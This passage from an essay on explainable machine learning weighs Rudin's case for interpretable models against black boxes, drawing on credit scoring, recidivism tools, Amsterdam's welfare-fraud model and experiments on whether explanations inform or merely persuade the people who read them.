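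The harm an error does also depends on how the explanation is used, so the same method can be a good tool for an analyst and an unacceptable source of reasons for a lender. Suppose a method correctly names the predictor that did most to lower an applicant's score in 70% of cases. An analyst who uses it to investigate 100 strange results will waste some time on the 30 it gets wrong. A lender that uses it to write 10,000 refusal letters will give 3,000 people a false main reason, and none of them will be able to tell.

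A lender could reduce this risk by testing each reason before sending it. If the letter gives debt as the reason, the lender can lower the debt in the application, run the model again and see whether the applicant now passes. If she does, her debts made the difference to this model's result. But if income and debt had always moved together in the lender's records, another model with the same accuracy might have made no use of her debts, and the lender could not tell from the test which model was right about who repays.

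## Should high-stakes decisions use only models simple enough to read?

An agency that can read its own model does not need a separate method to explain it. For this reason, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants courts, hospitals and lenders to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models, which a person can follow directly. The usual objection is that readable models make more mistakes, which harm patients or honest borrowers.

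### Why Rudin would stop explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is mainly concerned with explanations that come from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the simpler model gave the same output as the black box in every case, an agency could use it instead. So if the agency still needs the black box, the simpler model must give a different output in some cases. A model that agrees with the black box on 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%.

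Two models can agree for different reasons, so a stand-in's explanation may be wrong even if a lender uses it only for applicants on whom both models agree. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A stand-in that used race could reproduce many of the model's outputs. Its explanation would attribute a black defendant's prediction to his race, although the original model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

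Rudin has shown that no short imitation of a black-box model can match it everywhere, but short statements about the model can still be true. This part of the argument does not cover counterfactual explanations, which do not try to imitate the whole model.

The case for readable models therefore depends heavily on a second step, which says that an agency can usually have one without losing accuracy. Rudin calls the set of reasonably accurate models for a given dataset its Rashomon set:

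Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ lowest error + ε

Here ε is the small loss of accuracy that people will accept, such as one percentage point. The set may be large because limited data cannot single out one best model. If it is large and its models differ a good deal, simpler functions can probably approximate some of them well, and the set may then contain those simpler functions too. The ministry's four rules for claims and vacancies were such a set, and all four were short.

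This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Rudin says only that the set "probably" contains one. If there is plenty of data and the pattern is intricate, the set could be small and contain no model a person can read.

Rudin also gives practical reasons. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a model with five entries, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who does not know this cannot allow for it. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly.

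### A model that fits on a card

Rudin's example of a readable model estimates the chance that police will arrest someone within three years of release from prison.

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| 2 or more prior arrests | +1 |
| 5 or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Any prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

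| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man of 23 with exactly two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for his age, so his risk is 73.1%. At 25 he would have one point and a risk of 50%, and at 40 he would have no points and a risk of 26.9%. He can work all this out himself, and he can see at once that removing a mistaken arrest from his record would lower his score by one point.

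The risks follow a formula, risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − total)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A computer chose the rows and the points by making this quantity as small as possible:

error on past cases + λ × number of rows

The number λ is the penalty for each extra row. If the error is the share of past cases the model gets wrong and λ is 0.01, the computer adds a row only if this corrects at least 1% of the cases. The search is hard because points must be whole numbers, but Rudin reports that recent methods can solve such problems within minutes for a moderate number of predictors.

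The man can also see from the table that being under 25 raises his estimated risk by 23 percentage points, and he can object to that. The table makes it easy to ask whether a court may hold his age against him, and whether arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, are the right thing to predict. Answering those questions requires a justification, which the table does not provide.

Models larger than a points table can also be readable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats points tables as a special case of linear formulas, and linear formulas as a special case of additive models. An additive model adds up a separate curve for each predictor, much as Buckmann and Potjagailo's inflation model adds up its blocks, so a person can study one curve at a time. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern in a pneumonia model of this type, which also had some curves for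 pairs of predictors. Additive models can fit far more complicated data than a points table can, but nobody could work through dozens of curves in their head.

### The older evidence on accuracy

The idea that simple models do almost as well as complex ones is old. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets.

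In the most famous comparison, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS against a simpler formula, using records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend in 65.4% of cases. The formula, which used only age and number of previous convictions, was correct in 66.8%. Rudin reports a similar result for three if–then rules based on age, sex and previous offences.

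But COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and it would be readable if its owner published it. So this comparison is weak evidence about complexity. Dressel and Farid provided a better test by training a flexible machine-learning method on seven predictors. It was right 65.2% of the time and did not beat the two-predictor formula either.

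In 2018 FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, ran a competition that asked entrants to predict defaults with a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a prize. Rudin says readable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data. She was a contestant and the comparison covers only one dataset, but it concerns a real lending problem.

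The largest of these tests was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple benchmark formula with four predictors. For grades and material hardship, their squared error was about 20% lower than that of guessing the average, and for the other outcomes it was about 5% lower.

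In the rearrest and family studies, simple models were almost as accurate as complex ones, partly because nobody could predict the outcomes well. If most of what decides an outcome is missing from the data, a complex model has few extra patterns to find. Matching a complex model's accuracy is then a weak reason to use a simple one. A two-predictor formula that is wrong for a third of defendants may match its rivals and still be too inaccurate to justify keeping someone in jail.

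Researchers have also questioned whether models that look simple are easier to understand. In a 2022 experiment on two public policy problems, researchers tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and name its most important predictor. People sometimes understood black boxes as well as models considered readable, and the researchers found no direct trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well people understood it.

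### What newer comparisons show

Loan files and benefit claims are tabular data, in which each case is a row and each predictor a column. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 kinds of model on 51 tabular datasets, which they had selected by hand from 1,053. They used Elo ratings, as chess players do, in which

expected wins per loss = 10^(rating gap / 400)

A tuned combination of gradient-boosted models had a rating of 1532, compared with 919 for linear models. The 613-point gap means that the combination would beat the linear models about 34 times for every loss. On this evidence, anyone who replaces gradient boosting with a linear formula should expect to lose some accuracy.

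How much they lose is another matter, because Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one. *XNNTab* (2025) gives the sizes for seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, on three of them. On three others it was more than 0.4 behind, which would make it useless as a replacement. A single decision tree did much better on those. If the better of these two models is chosen for each dataset, the shortfall is below 0.04 on four datasets and reaches 0.19 on the worst. (Some of those trees may be too large to read.)

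Additive models narrow the accuracy gap further. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability for tabular data. A readable model therefore doesn't have to be less accurate, although it may still be less accurate on a particular lender's data.

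The lender also cannot look up which readable model to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, additive models built from boosted trees were among the best, along with a method that searches for short formulas. For yes–no outcomes such as default, the ranking changed from dataset to dataset, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which method would do best. So a lender that tries one readable model, finds it inaccurate and buys a black box has not tested enough readable models.

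Meanwhile the strongest black boxes have improved. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a model of that name has a rating of 1866 on TabArena's 51 datasets, 866 points above a standard random forest, and that a slower variant ranks first. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how these newer models work. Developers first train a neural network on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A user then gives it past cases with their outcomes, along with a new case, and the network predicts the new outcome without any further training. The prediction depends on the whole network and on all the past cases supplied to it, whereas boosted trees would at least give a lender a set of trees fitted to its own borrowers.

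The same technique could also produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions GAMformer, a pretrained network that estimates the curves of an additive model in one pass. The predictions come from these curves, which people can read even though nobody can read the network.

TabArena leaves out data in which time matters, so its ratings are a poor guide to economic forecasting. In forecasting, a model's readability also depends on more than the number of predictors. Buckmann and Joseph's black boxes forecast unemployment well with ten hand-picked predictors, but a straight-line formula using the same ten did clearly worse.

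Rudin's claim that black boxes and readable models often show no significant difference in performance on data with meaningful predictors looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2018. The difference varies so much between datasets that each institution has to measure its own. One of Rudin's two policy proposals would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The stronger proposal would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. Neither would ban a black box that is clearly more accurate, and the reporting requirement would let outsiders judge whether the extra accuracy is worth having.

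### Auditing where interests conflict

Economists have argued that regulators should sometimes accept complex models they cannot read. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) consider a regulator that oversees a lender. The lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible, while the regulator may also want a smaller gap between ethnic groups or predictions that stay accurate in a recession.

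The regulator can insist on a formula with a few variables, which it can read and control completely. Or it can allow a complex model and look only at a short summary, which shows how the scores vary with a few chosen variables. In that case it sets the weights in the summary, and the lender decides everything else:

score = regulator's weights × the audited variables + the rest of the lender's preferred model

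Suppose having a credit line secured on a home suggests that an applicant will repay a loan in normal times but default in a recession. The lender counts it in her favour, and a regulator worried about recessions would count it against her. If they agree on everything else, the regulator only needs to control the weight on that one variable. If the regulator instead forced the lender to use a simple model, the lender would lose the other complicated patterns in the data.

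More generally, the paper proves that when the two sides want different predictions, the audit is better for the regulator whenever a few variables can capture their disagreement more accurately than a simple formula can capture the regulator's ideal model. Requiring a simple model is better if the disagreement is large and spread over too many variables for a short audit to detect.

The choice of audited variables also matters. A general summary uses the variables that best explain repayment, while a targeted one uses those most closely related to the conflict, such as variables that differ between ethnic groups. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise deciding exactly what one wants to know before examining a model.

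Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was gradient boosting with 518 variables, and the simple formulas and summaries used five. The researchers left ethnicity out of the models and estimated it from names and addresses to measure the gap between ethnic groups. They assumed the lender would approve anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%.

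| Model | Approval gap between majority and minority (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted audit raised the error by about 10% and almost eliminated the gap. The lender's simple formula raised the error by 18% and left a gap of 1.79 points. On these figures, a regulator that required simple formulas would get less equality and less accuracy than one that required the targeted audit.

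The results for recessions are less clear. In a simulated bad economy, the complex model with a targeted audit had an error of 0.156, against 0.196 for the lender's simple formula. In good times the simple formula did better, with an error of 0.104 against 0.125. Blattner and colleagues describe the audited complex models as better for both sides. But they also assume that the lender gives bad times a weight of 20%. With that weight, the average error is 0.131 for the audited model and 0.123 for the simple formula, so the lender would prefer its own formula to the audit.

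Rudin could object that a linear formula with five variables is a weak comparison. The study did not include an additive model with curves for thirty variables, which might have come much closer to gradient boosting. Its theory also assumes that the regulator knows as much as the lender about how borrowers behave, and knows where its interests conflict with the lender's. A regulator that audits for ethnic gaps may miss a lender's bias against single parents.

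The audit also serves only the regulator. A refused applicant still has no rule she can read, and a summary of how the scores behave on average does not show her what counted in her own case. A lender in Europe would have to find another way to give her the explanation that CK won the right to receive.

### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

Amsterdam followed much of the advice in this debate. According to the newspaper Trouw, biased algorithms that Dutch authorities used to catch benefit fraud had harmed innocent people, and the city wanted to avoid repeating that harm. Its system, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigations, and treat vulnerable groups fairly.

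Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is based on code and documents the city handed over and on tests the city ran for the journalists. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from boosted trees, with 15 predictors that did not include gender or ethnic background. A caseworker could see how much each predictor added to an applicant's score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

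The city also asked for outside opinions. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists assessments of data protection, human rights and ethics. The city presented the plan to its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, and members objected. Hans de Zwart of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom had advised the city informally for almost two years. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that he was shocked to hear that the city planned to run every welfare application through an algorithm. He thought that using it on real people raised fundamental problems that nobody could fix, but the city went ahead.

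To test for bias, it first had to say what bias was. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of those needing no investigation whom it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged people whom it flags wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

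The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. Calculation cannot determine which measure is right. The city chose the second, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the results without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely. The city's caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

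The city retrained the model after changing how much each past case counted. Among people whose applications had needed investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. It did the reverse for everyone else. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, though parents fared worse than before on one measure.

From June to August 2023 the city used the new model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city was investigating more people than before, and its investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem. The city abandoned the project in late November 2023.

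Lighthouse Reports traces part of the failure to the training data. In the past cases that the city used for training, more than half of the applications had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that in training exactly half the cases needed investigation, that in reality 7% do, and that nothing else is different. A score of 0.56 then means a chance of only about 9%:

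odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

A higher cut-off could have corrected this. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain, even with a readable model. The 15 curves showed how the model scored an application, but not whether past investigators had judged people correctly or which groups the model would wrongly flag the following summer. Finding that out required checking the results of real investigations.

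So the city could explain every score and still not justify using the model, which failed by the city's own standards. Amsterdam's experience doesn't support using a more complex model either, because a black box trained on the same cases would have learned from the same doubtful judgements. Even if the pilot had met all its targets, the city would still have needed to answer de Zwart and the Participation Council on whether it should be scoring welfare applicants at all.

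## Do explanations help people judge a prediction, or only persuade them?

Amsterdam's caseworkers could see how much each predictor added to an applicant's score. Researchers have tested in experiments whether similar explanations help people notice when a model is wrong.

These experiments measure several possible effects of an explanation. Suppose the labour ministry shows its minister why its model forecasts a one-point rise in unemployment. She may understand the model, which a researcher can test by asking her what it would forecast for another month. She may spot a mistake, such as a forecast distorted by a mistyped figure. She may trust the model more, which researchers measure with a questionnaire or by how closely she follows its forecasts. And she or the public may accept a decision based on the forecast without protesting or appealing.

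An explanation can improve one of these results while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. If a ministry reports only that people trusted its model more after an explanation, it has not shown that they became better at judging the model.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. Most also had help from a linear model that explained 82% of the variation in prices.

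The researchers used two versions of the formula, one with two of the facts and one with all eight, and either showed people the coefficients or hid them. This made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment except one, so differences among the four groups with a model came almost entirely from how the researchers presented it.

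In the first experiment, 1,250 people each assessed twelve apartments. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it best. But on ten ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people whose model used eight facts and a hidden formula. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because on average the model was more accurate than they were.

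The last two apartments tested whether people could spot mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, those who saw the formula again made larger errors than those who didn't, and people without any model did best.

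A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, had similar results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layouts. In a third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

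The participants in the first two experiments were members of the public who received a flat fee, so bad estimates didn't reduce their pay. Analysts who work with formulas every day might do better. The hidden model was also as simple as the visible one, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether people are worse at judging complex models than simple ones.

They do count against the idea that people who can read a model will catch its mistakes as they use it. The researchers who found the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model were studying its rules before anyone used it on patients, and had time to ask whether each rule made medical sense. A caseworker with fifty applications to process is more like the people pricing apartments.

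### More agreement, whether the model is right or wrong

Several earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when a model explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the models in these studies were usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. People who follow such a model more often will make better decisions, even without learning to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

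Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, and some saw the model's recommendation and the model's confidence in it, such as 63%. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommendation, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

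On the beer reviews, the model alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

People nevertheless liked some of the explanations. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights hand-picked by one of the researchers rated the model's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. A company that surveyed its users would conclude that these explanations worked.

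Although overall accuracy did not change, explanations often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 100 reviews, of which the model gets 84 right and 16 wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that people follow (out of 84) | 80 | 82 |
| Wrong recommendations that people follow (out of 16) | 8 | 10 |
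| People's final answers that are right | 88 | 88 |
| People's final answers that agree with the model | 88 | 92 |

The explanation has made people agree with the model more often without making them any more accurate. In general,

change in accuracy = (share right × extra agreement when right) − (share wrong × extra agreement when wrong)

Here the gain from following more right recommendations and the loss from following more wrong ones are both 2 percentage points, so they cancel out. But suppose conditions change and the model is now wrong 32% of the time, while people respond to its explanations as before. They follow about 2.4% more of its right recommendations and 12.5% more of its wrong ones, for a net loss of about 2.4 percentage points (0.68 × 2.4 − 0.32 × 12.5). An explanation that did no harm in testing could therefore make an official's decisions worse when the model starts making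 more errors.

The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a review, people who saw its reasons were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to rely on the model less after seeing such obvious errors. Explanations may therefore be more useful to people who already know enough to dispute them.

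The researchers also tried giving arguments for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who rightly distrusts a recommendation still has to work out the correct answer.

These experiments predate today's language models, and online workers may not behave as officials do. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, concludes that these tools have so far had little or no effect on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in research on how judges respond to such advice. If judges mostly keep to their own view, an explanation is less likely to either mislead or help them.

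### Accepting an unfavourable ruling

People usually see an explanation of a decision only after it has gone against them. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, who asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation.

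The researchers measured cognitive trust, which is confidence that the process is reliable, and affective trust, which is emotional confidence in the process. All answers were on seven-point scales.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

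The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a stronger sense that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of that sense, accounting for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

Courts have good reason to treat people with respect, including those who lose, but people can feel respected even when the court is wrong. The published figures do not separate correct rulings from mistaken ones, so they cannot show whether the explanations helped people recognise a ruling they should challenge. Participants only imagined losing, and someone facing eviction might be harder to reassure.

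Fewer appeals would save time, money and distress if every decision were right. When some decisions are wrong, whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on who stops appealing. The table uses invented figures for an agency that refuses benefits to 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. In this example, an appeal succeeds only if the refusal was wrong.

| Explanation | Appeals by the 900 rightly refused | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | Total appeals | Mistakes left |
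|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 60 | 600 | 40 |
| Reassuring | 360 | 40 | 400 | 60 |
| Informative | 270 | 80 | 350 | 20 |

The reassuring explanation makes everyone a third less likely to appeal. The agency handles 200 fewer appeals, but 20 more people go without money they are entitled to. This is worthwhile only if wrongly denying one person is less bad than handling ten appeals, which is hard to believe if the money pays someone's rent.

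The informative explanation discourages people who have no case from appealing and encourages those who do. It leads to even fewer appeals, and only 20 mistakes remain. An agency that counts only appeals would consider both explanations a success, because it would not see how many mistakes remained.

Researchers know little about whether explanations from British courts would help people judge a prediction or only persuade them. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how individuals were affected when AI was used to sort, advise on or decide their cases in a UK justice setting. The evaluations covered efficiency and task performance well, but gave much less coverage to people's understanding and the fairness of the process.

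Another weakness of questionnaires about trust is that people tend to approve of a system that gives them what they want. A team including the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer varied the outcome and the transparency of AI systems that allocated resources, in an experiment with 929 people. Whether the outcome was favourable predicted trust, acceptance and perceived fairness better than any other single factor. If a lender surveys its customers about its model, the answers may depend heavily on how many of them it approved.

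Greater acceptance can still be valuable where a decision has no single correct answer. Democracies depend on the losers of a vote accepting results they dislike. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and a display showed these experiences next to the predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, using the display increased trust, perceived legitimacy and understanding of other people's views, even though every decision went against the participants' own preferences.

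Learning why others disagree helps people understand other citizens, but it doesn't help them judge whether the predicted support is accurate. The personal stories might have made the decision look just as legitimate even if that prediction had been badly wrong.

### What people say they want

In surveys, people say they value explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants wanted AI to be interpretable regardless of whether it was accurate or how much it decided by itself. They thought interpretability mattered more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first.

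Two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, considered the same choice at greater length. The Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) and a health research centre in Manchester wanted to know whether AI should always explain decisions that affect people's lives, even if this makes the decisions less accurate. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation that designs such juries, helped to run them. Each jury had 18 members, who discussed four scenarios.

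van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, found that the jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare. Elsewhere they valued explanations as much as accuracy, or more. Jurors who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of decisions on individuals and society, and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explanations wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and wanted humans to be able to find and correct bias.

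These reasons help explain why people might answer differently about hospitals and courts. A patient with a suspected stroke and her doctor want the same outcome, and later tests can often show whether the diagnosis was right. Knowing why the model suspected a stroke does not treat it. In court, the defendant and the prosecutor want different outcomes, and no test can show which sentence is correct. The defendant needs reasons so that he can dispute the decision or learn what would count in his favour next time. The meaning of accuracy is also less clear in court, because a model may accurately predict rearrest without showing that someone deserves to be in prison.

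The difference is not absolute. A patient who is denied a kidney because a model ranked someone else higher is competing for something scarce, like an applicant for a job or a benefit. She has reason to ask how the hospital chose, even if she would not ask how it diagnosed her. This fits Nussberger and colleagues' finding that people care more about interpretability when resources are scarce.

The juries preferred accuracy, but their organisers had also told them to assume that explanations might reduce it. Comparisons of readable models and black boxes show that for tabular data this loss can be small or absent. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future*, a study of citizens' juries on AI, concludes that juries can bring in voices that AI ethics often leaves out, but that a narrow framing of the problem can limit what jurors contribute. If the organisers had asked whether a city should score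 welfare applicants at all, jurors might have discussed that instead of explainability.

People may also ask for an explanation because they doubt that a decision is right. In the experiments Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, people thought AI judges less fair than human ones, but a hearing and a more interpretable ruling narrowed the gap. People seemed to prefer human judges largely because of their beliefs about how accurate the outcome was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case. If so, good evidence of accuracy might satisfy some people who ask for reasons, but an explanation that only sounds thorough could also satisfy them, even without that evidence.

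Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people affected by a decision want to know why the outcome is justified, not only how a system produced it, because they see the system as carrying out the intentions and values of the institution behind it.

### A convincing case for any forecast

Language models can now give every forecast a persuasive explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations from 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could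 win £1,000 bonuses.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching. Other large experiments reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also found that the amount of factual detail mattered more than tailoring messages to the listener, though studies of tailoring conflict.

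Facts persuade people better than flattery does, but a system can mislead people with true facts by leaving others out. Suppose a finance ministry follows 40 economic indicators, of which 12 point to a recession and 28 do not. A language model told to defend a recession forecast can list all 12 with dates, figures and historical parallels. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong, but a reader would see a dozen reasons to expect a recession without learning that most of the indicators don't point to one.

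If a system could produce an equally convincing argument for the opposite forecast, a minister can't use the quality of its argument to judge which forecast is right. The facts in the argument may still be useful, but the minister needs to know how the system selected them. The argument may also have little connection to what produced the forecast.

Distrusting AI may not protect people from being persuaded by it. In two survey studies by the psychologist Bertram Malle and a co-author, AI advice persuaded people as strongly as human advice, although they trusted and approved of the AI less. A minister could say she distrusts her ministry's language model and still change her mind after reading its briefing.

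Hearing the case against a forecast as well as the case for it is a poor safeguard if one side argues much better. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, in which AI advocates argued real appeal cases before an AI judge. The researchers varied which model argued for which side. Across 20 set-ups, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and more than 90% in the most uneven contests.

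Suttle points out that a judge should be open to persuasion, since otherwise there would be no point in hearing the parties. But a skilled advocate can win a weak case. A committee could reduce this risk by having the same model write arguments for and against the forecast, of equal length and using the same data. The committee would still have to judge the evidence for itself, and two equally skilled arguments could make a fairly certain forecast seem as likely to be wrong as right.

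### How to test whether an explanation informs

To show that an explanation informs people, an experiment has to include predictions that are wrong. If the model is right every time, an explanation that makes people obey it looks exactly like one that helps them judge it. The researchers then need to measure separately how often people follow right and wrong predictions:

discernment = share of right predictions followed − share of wrong predictions followed

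Someone who accepts every prediction has a discernment of 0, and so does someone who accepts predictions at random. In the invented example of 100 reviews, people without an explanation followed 95% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, a discernment of 45 points. People with an explanation followed 98% and 62.5%, a discernment of about 35 points. Their accuracy was the same, but they were worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

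The experiment should also include two comparison groups. One should see only the prediction and the model's confidence, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues, because a percentage may help as much as an explanation. The other should see a dummy explanation that is as long and fluent as the real one but unrelated to what the model did. If the dummy raises trust as much as the real explanation does, the increase cannot come from what people learned about the model. Some people should also give their own estimate before they see the model's, to test whether this again helps them notice unusual cases.

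To test whether explanations help people judge decisions about themselves, researchers should count appeals against correct and incorrect refusals separately. This requires knowing which refusals were correct, which independent experts could establish by rechecking a random sample of files, including those of people who did not appeal. Any errors they found would have to be corrected, even if the explanation had persuaded the person to accept the refusal.

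Economic forecasts are harder to test because recessions are rare and committee members remember what happened in 2008. Researchers could instead simulate an economy, so that they know what causes its recessions, and plant faults in some of the forecasts. Each participant would estimate the probability of a recession before seeing the explanation and again afterward. The researchers would score each answer by its squared error, counting a recession as 1 and no recession as 0.

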